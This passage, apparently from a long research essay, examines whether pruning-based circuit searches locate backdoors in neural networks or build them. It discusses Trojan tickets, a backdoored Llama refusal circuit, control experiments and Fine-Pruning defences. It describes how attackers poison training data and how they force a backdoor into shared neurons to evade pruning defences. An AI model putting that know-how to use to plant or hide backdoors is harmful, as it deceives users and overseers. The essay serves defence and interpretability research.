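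Luck is also a poor explanation for the overall results. The trigger search identified the correct class from the ticket in all eight settings tabulated earlier. If each success were luck with a 41% chance, all eight would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. Chen and colleagues also tested a face-recognition dataset with 1,283 classes, where five random collapses would hit the target only 0.4% of the time. The search again identified the correct class from the ticket, but it identified a wrong one from the dense network.

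However, having more classes makes a *biased* collapse more plausible. If the attacker relabels 1% of the face pictures, the target class gains about thirteen times as many pictures as an average class has. A network reduced to guessing would then probably output the target class. But a ticket that always gave this answer would need almost no trigger, and the trigger that the search recovered for the face dataset was large.

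### What happened when another search became too flexible

A similar dispute arose over *causal abstraction*, a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, stores the answer, and uses it in the next step.

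To test this, researchers look for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates should represent the stored answer. The researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert back and let the network finish. The map scores well if the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Gradient descent trains the map for a high score, just as it trains a mask for a high attack success rate.

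Researchers usually allow only linear maps, often just rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They proved that *any* algorithm for a task then fits *any* network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
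- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Each input produces distinct activity, so an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input and steer the network to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

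The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, although Méloux and colleagues cite it as a proof about random ones. The evidence on random networks comes from experiments. The four-object algorithm matched a small random network on more than 80% of tests when the map was flexible enough.

The results on language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task described earlier and four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four models before any training. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them.

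Linear maps, the more restricted search, were much better at distinguishing a network that had learned something from one that hadn't. In the largest model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its score roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. The difference between linear and more flexible maps resembles the difference between a magnitude threshold and a learned mask.

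The experiments also illustrate why a map's freedom sets only an upper limit on what a search can find. For one proposed algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, even the flexible maps scored about 50%. If the theorem's conditions hold, a perfect map exists, but the search didn't find it. Sutter and colleagues think their map was still too small.

Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps if there is good reason to think that a network stores a feature linearly. Otherwise, a map's accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that. They also recommend testing the map on new kinds of input. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training.

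Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very contrived, because the map still gives a researcher control over the network. But in their view, not every such claim *explains* the network. A good explanation should let a researcher predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and preferably after further training. They expect contrived maps to fail at this because such maps use features foreign to how the network works.

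The Trojan tickets pass only a weak version of this test. They work on unseen photographs, but these carry the same patch as the training data. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, a better test would be whether a ticket can be used to predict which altered patches will fool the dense network.

Restricting the search doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) went back to linear maps and allowed only slightly more than a rotation. A rotation has to read information and write it back along the same direction in the network's activity, but their map could read along one direction and write along a largely different one. That was enough to make the language model Pythia-1b appear to choose between singular and plural verbs according to whether the subject was a man or a woman, which no competent model of English would do. The map had read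 gender and written grammatical number, joining two features that the model keeps separate.

A more plausible example came from Llama-3.1-8B, where the same kind of map seemed to find the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that other parts of the model might have compensated, but the result is still strong evidence that the model wasn't using those dimensions to add.

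How much a pruning search can build depends on what the network already contains, as well as on how free the search is. A trained network has many useful parts, and even a fairly restricted search can join two of them in a way the network never does. Masks can't add connections, but they can delete whatever normally keeps two parts from producing an effect together.

### How far the objection reaches for each method

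If a researcher prunes once by magnitude and doesn't retrain, the supermask objection barely applies, because the remaining weights keep their original values and the search could optimize only a threshold. An accidental cancellation could still mislead the researcher, as in the toy networks.

The tickets that Chen and colleagues found by one-shot magnitude pruning deserve much of this credit. The mask came from the sizes of trained weights, so the search could not tune it to the trigger. But Chen and colleagues describe pruning as a cycle that ends with fine-tuning, so they may have retrained these tickets too, which would have changed the weights' values. Applying the mask without retraining, the missing test mentioned earlier, would settle this case too.

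The objection that pruning manufactured the circuit is weak against a SNIP mask if the researcher scores a trained, backdoored network on ordinary data. It is stronger if the researcher uses only triggered images, because SNIP then selects for the response the researcher hopes to find. Neither case applies if SNIP chooses the mask before training, because the network has no backdoor yet.

The objection applies fully to learned masks when the search rewards the attacker's output, as it did for the Llama circuit. That circuit's unretrained weights, whole-neuron masks and near-zero refusal rate on clean requests make it less likely that the search built it from unrelated parts. They don't rule this out, because the search had perhaps 57,000 bits to choose from.

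For the 135-weight ticket, plain retraining is a bigger concern than the supermask theorems. The best defense of the ticket is that one-shot pruning also produced winning tickets, so the long sequence of cuts can't be essential to the effect. It remains unclear how much the final training contributed.

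## What happens when the same search is run on networks without the backdoor?

Researchers can measure what a search builds by running the same search on a network that never learned the behaviour. Counting what the search can adjust gives only an upper limit on what it could have built.

Bayes' rule shows how much the result matters. Let $H$ be the claim that the dense network computes its backdoor in a few weights. Finding a working subnetwork multiplies the odds of $H$ by

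$$\frac{P(\text{search succeeds} \mid H)}{P(\text{search succeeds} \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose the search succeeds on 95% of networks that have a backdoor circuit. If it also succeeds on 90% of those that don't, a success multiplies the odds that a network has one by only 1.06. If it succeeds on just 5% of those that don't, a success multiplies the odds by 19. This multiplier is the first success rate divided by the second. Pruning a backdoored network can only help estimate the first rate, so the same search must also be run on control networks without the backdoor to estimate the second.

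### Control tasks

Image researchers were using controls of this kind by 2018. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture a classifier supposedly relied on. They compared the highlights for a trained network with those for an untrained network of the same architecture. They also pointed out that a simple edge detector, which uses no information about any network, produces similar-looking pictures.

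*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a control that uses the same network but a different task. Probes are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to predict something like each word's part of speech. When a probe is accurate, the network may have encoded parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them by itself. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real ones, and trained the probe to predict the random tags. No language model can have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*.

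On ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right and 92.8% of the random ones. A simpler, linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes look equally good on the real tags, but the first did nearly as well on tags that mean nothing. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real ones almost unchanged.

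A probe's score on a control task also depends on the network, though. To memorize a random tag for each word, the probe needs network activity that identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. The same caution applies to a mask search on a trained network, where a fake task measures what the search can build out of features the network already has.

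### Masks on BERT, trained and reset

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) replaced the probe with a learned mask. They froze the weights of Google's language model BERT and used gradient descent to choose which neurons to keep for a grammatical task. The mask had about 55,000 on-off switches, which gave the search roughly as much freedom as the search for the Llama circuit had.

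They ran the search on three versions of BERT. The first was the trained model. The second kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, but had its layers reset to random weights. The third had both reset. For comparison, they also trained all the weights of each version on each task. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, working out which word each word depends on grammatically (dependency parsing), and finding the names of people, places and organizations. The scores are out of 100.

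| Task | What training could change | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | All weights | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | All weights | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | All weights | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

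A subnetwork of BERT tags the part of speech of 93% of words correctly, but a mask on random layers reaches almost 88%. Only about six points therefore depend on what BERT's layers had learned. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embeddings, which identify the word, usually provide enough information to tag it. Without the control, the 93% score could easily be mistaken for evidence of a grammar circuit.

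On dependency parsing, which requires context, masks scored 47 points higher on the trained model than on the fully reset one. When training could change all the weights, the gap was only 15 points. The mask search was therefore much better than retraining at distinguishing a network that had learned some grammar from one that hadn't. This is encouraging for learned masks, but less so for the Trojan tickets, which were almost certainly retrained.

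Cao and colleagues trained the mask together with a new classification head, a final stage that turns BERT's activity into tags or grammatical links. They don't report the head's scores without a mask, so it isn't clear how much of the 39.84 the mask contributed. The head probably contributed a lot, because scores on parts of speech and dependency parsing were still good when the mask had just 72 switches and could remove only whole weight matrices. The searches for backdoor circuits keep the network's own output layer, so a control on them would be easier to interpret.

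Cao and colleagues also raised the penalty on size to get smaller subnetworks, then looked at where the surviving weights were. In the trained model, the subnetworks clustered in particular layers. Those for parts of speech were lowest, followed by those for dependency parsing and then names. Earlier research had found the same order by other methods. In the model with reset layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly across layers.

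This clustering is more relevant to a claim about localization than the scores are. There is no obvious reason why a search that builds a function from scratch would favor one random layer over another, so the clustering probably reflects something in the trained model. But it locates a task only to within a few of BERT's twelve layers, which is far less precise than claiming that a backdoor is in 135 particular weights.

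### Isolating half of a task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, ran a control much closer to the one needed in the backdoor dispute. They wanted to know whether networks use separate components for the two parts of a task. In their main example, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks this rule. It could use one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or compare each image with a stored template of the combination.

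To look for an "inside" detector, Lepori and colleagues froze the trained network and learned a mask over its weights on a new task in which only "inside" mattered, with a penalty for every weight the mask kept. They then tested the resulting subnetwork on two sets of images, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" half of the rule and one where it broke only the "touching" half. Guessing gives 25% on both. A separate "inside" detector should do well on the first set and badly on the second. They also deleted the subnetwork from the full network. If "inside" and "touching" were separate, what remained should fail on the first set and still do well on the second.

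They did this for three rules. Each rule combines two of the properties "inside", "touching" and "same number of shapes", which gives six cases. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, isolation produced the expected pattern in all six cases, with a statistically significant effect each time. Deletion had a significant effect in three.

Lepori and colleagues knew about the supermask results, so they repeated the mask training on networks with random weights. The masks again produced subnetworks that could judge one property and not the other. The isolation results did not differ significantly (at the 5% level) between trained and random networks in any of the six ResNet-50 cases. The deletion results differed significantly in three cases: both halves of the inside-and-number rule, and "touching" in the number-and-touching rule. They did not differ significantly for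 either half of the inside-and-touching rule, which the paper uses to explain the method.

They ran the same experiment on BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, with sentences instead of images. The rules were about grammatical agreement, such as a singular subject with a singular verb. Isolation did distinguish trained from random networks in three of four cases, though perhaps in the wrong direction. If the variable in their analysis marks the random networks, as its label suggests, the random networks isolated a single property more cleanly than the trained ones. Deletion distinguished them in all four cases. Removing the subnetwork from a random BERT often improved its performance on the property the subnetwork was supposed to handle, whereas removing a separate detector would make it worse.

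Three details affect how much weight these comparisons can carry.

- There were at most three trained networks for each rule, so a real difference could easily have missed significance. All six isolation coefficients for ResNet-50 have the same sign, which hints that the random networks may have been slightly worse.
- The trained networks got more help. For each one, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of the mask search and kept the one whose deletion result looked most like separate parts. The random networks then used those same settings, with no search of their own. This makes the isolation result more damaging, because the random networks kept up without that advantage. It makes the deletion result a little less impressive.
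- A random network has little to lose. After deletion, the random ResNet-50s were at chance on both sets of images, so the difference between the two was zero. Comparing the trained networks with them is then much the same as checking whether the trained networks' difference is above or below zero, which Lepori and colleagues had already done.

Passing the isolation test is still weaker evidence than passing the deletion test. The search optimizes the subnetwork for the behavior that the isolation test measures, and with millions of weights to choose from, it succeeds on random networks too, so the top and bottom of the fraction above are both close to one. A subnetwork is less likely to pass the deletion test by accident, because the result depends on what the *rest* of the network can do, which mask training doesn't optimize directly.

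Like the supermasks, these masks were far larger than a Trojan ticket. For ResNet-50, they kept between 0.4% and 42% of the prunable weights, and even the smallest kept about 94,000.

### Controls from 2025 and 2026

More recent controls suggest that the result depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's activity as a combination of many "features", with only a few active at a time. A second language model writes a description of each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Across the Pythia family of models, the scores were often similar whether the model was trained or had random weights. The gap was clearer in the smallest models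 and narrower in the largest, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models features at every depth mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a feature is.

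Heap and colleagues also compared two random versions of Pythia. One used the model's actual starting weights, and the other used new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights in each matrix. On several measures, the second version gave results closer to those of the trained model. A control that uses ordinary starting weights can therefore make a method look better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones than it is, just because the control's weights differ in size from the trained ones.

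Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, did better with a more restricted method. It looks for concepts in a language model using only whether each number in the model's activity is positive or negative, with no gradient descent. It detected essentially all of the 175 test concepts in four trained models, but none in two untrained models and 11 in a third. This fits the pattern seen with linear and flexible alignment maps, that the less a method can adjust, the more its success depends on the model having been trained.

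The control most like a fake backdoor is in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, where Drori (2026) pruned small language models on a task that no model would have learned. Drori used the pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and also reproduced that paper's main results. Gao and colleagues (2025) had trained models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them further to find the small circuit responsible for each of several simple tasks.

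The real task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went to the shop," with "she" for a female name or "he" for a male one. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" instead of "she" and "is" instead of "he". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes.

The search produced a compact circuit for a behaviour that the model didn't have, which is what critics of pruning worry about. But this circuit needed three times as many nodes as the one for the real task, so its size was some evidence that the behaviour wasn't there, even though the search succeeded. The nonsense task also kept half of the real task, distinguishing male from female names. The model could already do that, so the search only had to connect the distinction to the wrong words.

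Drori found a likely reason such small circuits work. Language models rescale their activity just before producing an output. Suppose a hundred nodes each contribute slightly to the right answer. If pruning keeps only five, the total activity is much smaller, so the rescaling amplifies their contributions. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same performance.

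Some studies instead compare the discovered circuit with a random one of the same size in the same network. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, includes this among its checks, and Chen and colleagues' random pruning is a similar test. The comparison is worth doing, but a supermask would pass it too, since a trained mask on a random network easily beats a random mask on the same network. Passing therefore shows that the choice of weights mattered, but not whether the original network was using them.

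### Controls for Trojan tickets

Four controls would test whether a search finds backdoors or makes them. Each changes one thing and leaves the rest of the search unchanged, including the number of weights it may keep.

| Control | Prediction if pruning finds the circuit | Prediction if pruning makes the circuit | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Search fails or needs many more weights | Search succeeds if it is free enough | Random weights are poor building material |
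| Network trained without the poisoned images | Search fails or needs many more weights | Search succeeds at about the same size | Natural weaknesses to small patterns |
| Backdoored network, decoy trigger it never saw | Search needs more weights than for the real trigger | Search does equally well with both triggers | The decoy may partly set off the real backdoor |
| Backdoored network, real trigger, wrong target class | Search needs more weights than for the real class | Search does equally well with both classes | The search can reuse the real patch detector |

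The untrained network is the easiest control to run and the least conclusive. If the search succeeds on it, the supermask objection applies in full. If the search fails, it may still be able to build a trigger response from trained weights, which worked much better than untrained ones in Mallya and colleagues' experiments.

A better comparison is a network trained from the same starting weights and on the same schedule, but with the poisoned pictures removed or correctly labelled. It has the features that a mask could recombine but has not learned to associate the patch with the target class.

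The decoy trigger and the wrong class each keep half of the backdoor. With a decoy patch and the real target class, the search might use the route from the patch detector to "automobile". With the real patch and the class "frog", it could keep the detector and change the route, much as Drori's nonsense circuit probably did. Researchers could also combine a decoy patch with a wrong class, so that the search can use neither half. If a backdoor circuit exists, the search should need the fewest weights for the real combination, more when one half matches, and the most when neither does. If the search makes the circuit, all four combinations should need about the same number.

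The score should be the attack success rate minus the share of clean images that the subnetwork assigns to the target class, so that a subnetwork that always gives the same answer scores zero. Suppose the real ticket sends 95% of triggered images and 3% of clean ones to the target, scoring 92 points, while the decoy's subnetwork sends 90% and 5%, scoring 85. The 7-point difference is the equivalent of selectivity, and it would be about as unimpressive as the 4.5 points of Hewitt and Liang's larger probe. Researchers should compare these scores over a range of subnetwork sizes, since Drori's two circuits both worked and differed mainly in how many nodes they needed.

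A clean network can respond to small patterns without an attacker's help. Many photographs of airplanes contain sky, so a classifier might treat a bright blue patch as slight evidence for "airplane". If pruning the clean twin gave a subnetwork that classified 30% of patched images as airplanes, it would be hard to tell whether the search had built the response or exposed an existing weakness. It would help to measure the unpruned twin's response to the same patch, use many decoys with random colours, and try every class as the target. If the unpruned twin barely reacted, a strong response in the pruned one would be less ambiguous.

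The backdoored network needs a similar check before anyone uses a decoy on it. If the dense network already sends many images with the decoy to the target class, the same result in a subnetwork may be real backdoor behaviour.

Chen and colleagues' main procedure retrains on poisoned pictures, so running it unchanged on a clean twin would teach the twin the backdoor. Both sides should therefore expect a working ticket. That result would confirm that the original ticket is weak evidence about the dense network, but it couldn't show what pruning contributes. To learn that, researchers would have to prune without retraining. Chen and colleagues' own experiment with clean data doesn't show it either, because it removed the poisoned pictures from both the search and the network's training.

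Two of the controls, a decoy trigger and a wrong target class, take very little extra work when the search uses one-shot magnitude pruning without retraining. The mask doesn't depend on the trigger or the target class, so researchers can put other patches on the test images, run the same subnetwork and count its predictions for every class.

The controls would be most informative for the Llama circuit, whose search had a lot of freedom but involved no retraining. Yu and colleagues planted the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a clean version of the model is also already available. They could run the search on the clean model with the same nonsense phrase, and on the backdoored model with a phrase it had never seen. The clean model can already refuse requests, so a mask would only have to connect the phrase to refusal. If a mask could do that with 1.7% of the neurons and without affecting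 clean requests, the published circuit would lose most of its value as evidence.

The search might succeed or fail by luck on a single clean twin. Méloux and colleagues, in their paper on dead salmons, recommend drawing several networks from the control condition and ranking the real result among them. With $B$ control networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so it takes 20 clean twins to get below the usual 5% threshold. They also suggest controls between a trained and a random network, such as a network with a single block of layers reset or a checkpoint from partway through training. For a backdoor, a checkpoint from before the network learned the trigger would be a natural choice.

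Even perfect controls could not rule out a backdoor that is spread thinly over thousands of weights. The denominator of the fraction includes networks with such a backdoor, because it covers every network without a *localized* one. Pruning such a network could keep a few of those weights and amplify them, as rescaling did in Drori's models. The same search would fail on the clean twin, which has no response to amplify, and would do worse with decoys. The controls would correctly show that the trigger response came from the backdoored network, but anyone judging by the small subnetwork would underestimate how much of that network produces it.

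## Does removing the subnetwork remove the backdoor?

If a dense network computes its backdoor in a few weights, deleting those weights should disable the backdoor and do little other damage. Testing this leaves nearly all the dense network's weights in place, so it avoids the main problem with running a subnetwork alone. Deletion can also mislead, as it did in the toy networks, but it provides a different kind of evidence. Defenders have deleted parts of backdoored networks since 2018, although they usually delete whole neurons and don't start from a subnetwork that works by itself.

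### Deleting the quiet neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) based a defence on this finding. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and instead runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activity of each neuron. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls too far.

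"Fine-Pruning" tested pruning on three backdoored networks. The first, a face recognition network, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The second recognized spoken digits and classified each digit as the next one up when a certain noise was present. The third misclassified traffic signs that had a Post-it note on them. In each network, only the last convolutional layer was pruned. Attack success dropped sharply after 68% to 82% of that layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the network, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

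A real defender can't measure the attack success rate, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. They also tested fine-tuning (briefly retraining the network on clean data) and pruning and fine-tuning combined. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
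| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The traffic-sign figures are harder to interpret because any wrong answer on a sign with a note counted as a success for the attacker.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of fine-tuning to the same separation of neurons. If a neuron is inactive on every clean input, gradient descent on clean data doesn't change its weights, so the backdoor remains. This explanation fits the results for spoken digits and traffic signs but not for faces, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. The face backdoor must have depended on something that clean training could change, even though some neurons were much more active on triggered faces than on clean ones.

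The pruning results are good evidence that these networks processed triggered and clean inputs partly in different neurons, but much weaker evidence that a backdoor occupies a small number of weights. The last convolutional layer of the spoken-digit network has 256 neurons with 3,456 incoming weights each, so deleting 68% of the neurons removes about 600,000 weights, compared with about 135 weights in the smallest Trojan ticket.

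Many of those deletions probably made no difference. Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning, which first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, then neurons that respond only to the trigger, and finally neurons necessary for processing clean inputs. A researcher who knows the trigger could delete only the second group, which would locate the backdoor more precisely.

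Pruning a single layer also reveals little about where the network detects the trigger. Everything a simple network like this one computes about its input has to pass through the last convolutional layer to reach the output, so blocking the signal there disables the backdoor even if an earlier layer recognizes the trigger.

Neurons are also the wrong unit for testing a claim about weights. Suppose a neuron outputs $3c + 4v$, where $c$ is 1 if the image contains a wheel and $v$ is 1 if it contains the trigger. Deleting the neuron damages both car recognition and the backdoor, so the two look inseparable, but deleting only the weight of 4 removes the backdoor and leaves the wheel detector intact. Neuron pruning can therefore fail even when a backdoor has its own weights, and when it succeeds, it doesn't identify which of a neuron's thousands of weights mattered. Deleting exactly the weights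 in a ticket would avoid both problems.

Most later defences still pruned neurons but chose them differently. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, replaces the ranking by activity with a learned mask. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using two nested optimizations to find the best mask over the channels of each convolutional layer (a channel is what Liu and colleagues call a neuron). Such a search has far more freedom than a ranking and can choose any deletion that serves its objective, whether or not the deleted neurons were computing the backdoor. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of where the backdoor was.

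### Backdoors that share neurons with normal processing

Liu and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could prevent the separation that their defence relied on. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its quiet neurons, and retrains the rest on poisoned data, which forces the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back and lowers their biases so they stay quiet. A defender who deletes the quietest neurons first will remove these decoys.

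This worked on all three networks. The backdoor in the face network survived until clean accuracy was below 23%. For spoken digits, cutting attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. For traffic signs, attack success stayed high despite the pruning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could work without neurons of its own by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by depending on how strongly a shared neuron responds.

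If the neurons were shared, fine-tuning on clean data should have become more effective, because clean inputs would now activate the neurons that carried the backdoor. This happened for traffic signs, where fine-tuning cut attack success from 90% to 42% but had barely affected the original attack. For spoken digits, fine-tuning was slightly less effective than against the original attack, leaving attack success at 52% instead of 44%.

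There may be no general answer to whether backdoors are localized. Even with the same architecture and task, the attacker's training method can determine whether pruning removes the backdoor easily or can't remove it without ruining the network's performance.

Sharing may also happen without the attacker trying to cause it. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, so the timing of the input matters as well as its content. The inputs were recordings from event cameras, which log each change in brightness at each pixel. The trigger changed only the timing, for example by squeezing a whole recording into one short burst. In this clean-label attack, they retimed only some of the target class's training recordings.

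They then pruned the second-to-last layer, starting with the least active neurons, and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4 points. Attack success didn't change in three of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. In the other three it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, but with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27, so the drops varied a lot between training runs. They didn't fine-tune after pruning.

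Riaño and colleagues say that pruning failed because the network learned the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. This is plausible, since every retimed recording also showed a genuine example of the target class, but they didn't measure which neurons responded to the trigger. Part of their argument is that clean-label poisoning never touches the weights, but the same is true of the poisoned data in the attacks that Liu and colleagues removed by pruning. Alternatively, a neuron could fire often on clean recordings without clean accuracy depending on it. Pruning by activity would leave that neuron in place, even if deleting it would remove only the backdoor. Measuring how each neuron's activity differs between clean and triggered recordings, and then pruning by that difference, would help settle which explanation is right.

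The method of Dunnett and colleagues takes partial sharing for granted. It learns one mask that should remove the backdoor and keep the normal behaviour, and an inverse mask that should do the opposite. Each channel has a score $a$, which determines the side it belongs to, and a score $s$, which determines how far both sides share it. Leaving out the smoothing that makes the masks trainable, they are

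$$m = [a > 0.5] + s\,[a < 0.5], \qquad \bar m = [a < 0.5] + s\,[a > 0.5],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. If $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, the first mask keeps the channel and the inverse mask deletes it. If $a = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, both keep it.

The defender has no triggered images, so the search generates substitutes. For each clean image, it looks for a change that misleads both the original network and the inverse-masked network in the same way. It then adjusts the masks so that the network under the first mask classifies the altered images correctly.

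Dunnett and colleagues report that this removes backdoors better than earlier pruning defences do and about as well as the best fine-tuning methods. It is particularly good at restoring the correct answer on triggered images, which is the result most relevant to localization. If a network again recognizes a frog with a patch on it as a frog, the deletion has removed whatever overrode the answer without destroying the processing that recognizes the frog. This suggests that some channels matter much more to the backdoor than to anything else.

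It doesn't suggest that those channels could produce the backdoor alone, because the inverse-masked network also keeps the shared channels. The sharing isn't a finding about backdoored networks either, because Dunnett and colleagues built it into their method. They did so partly because two masks with no channels in common would have to split the network into two working halves without emptying any layer.

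If other backdoors work like this, "where the backdoor is" could reasonably mean either the parts that only the backdoor needs or all the parts that turn a trigger into the attacker's answer. A subnetwork that works on its own has to include some version of all the parts that produce the answer, but a defender would want to delete only those specific to the backdoor.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

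Removing the backdoor by deleting a subnetwork doesn't establish that subnetwork as the backdoor's location, because many different subnetworks might pass the same test.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied how five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". To find a circuit, they tested the connections between a model's components one at a time and removed each one whose removal changed the output by less than a set amount. They repeated this for words ranging from rare to common, with three fresh samples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

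Circuits found in the same model with different samples of the same kind of words often differed greatly. On average, two such circuits shared between 38.5% (in the largest model) and 79.5% (in the smallest) of their combined connections. At 38.5%, two circuits of 1,000 connections each would share only about 556. They still worked about equally well, since a circuit found with one sample was 99% to 102% as accurate on a second sample as the circuit found with that second sample.

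Removing the circuit reduced the model's copying accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most 0.44% in the other six. A researcher who found only one of these circuits would have good evidence that it was both sufficient and necessary, and no sign that another search would return a substantially different one.

Different circuits can all be necessary because they overlap. Any set of connections that includes something indispensable will pass a removal test, whatever else it contains. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of word sample accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Connections that appeared for only one kind achieved nothing by themselves, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches found one mechanism surrounded by replaceable connections.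 Repeating a search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a sensible way to narrow down where a mechanism is.

They also found that a common shortcut hides much of this. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component, including those the search excluded. In the largest model, this made the connections common to all five kinds of sample look 85 percentage points more accurate than they were. Someone could make the same mistake with a pruned classifier by selecting a ticket's individual weights and then testing it with whole neurons kept.

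A removal test doesn't penalize a circuit for including useless parts, so it needs to be paired with a test that does. Shi and colleagues designed one for the six published circuits they examined. They add a random path to the circuit and measure how much the output changes when they cut one of the new connections. Repeating this shows how much cutting a useless connection typically changes the output. The circuit fails if cutting even one of its own connections changes the output no more than that.

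Two of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models failed the test for useless connections, and both were in GPT-2 Small. One handles the name-completion task described earlier. The other completes sentences like "the war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the first circuit's connections and half of the second's with little effect on how well each matched the model. Both circuits also failed the other two strict tests. The circuit for continuing repeated text passed two of the three tests, and the circuit for completing code documentation passed only the test for useless connections.

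Circuits can also differ because the search is sensitive to the examples it uses. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60% of the examples at random. They keep a component only if the search selects it in more than about 95% of the runs. At these settings, they can prove with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision to keep those components. In an image classifier's circuit for "digital watch", the method dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists and kept ones that responded to watch faces.

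A stable search is useful, but the circuit it finds may not be unique. Toy network B had two copies of the backdoor, so a search that always returned the same copy would be perfectly stable but miss the other. One-shot magnitude pruning has this kind of stability automatically.

Anani and colleagues measured each certified circuit's accuracy only on images of its own class, so a circuit for digital watches would score 100% if it labelled every image a digital watch. The Trojan ticket's attack success rate has the same ambiguity. On one collection of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the full network's behaviour there.

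### A matched removal test

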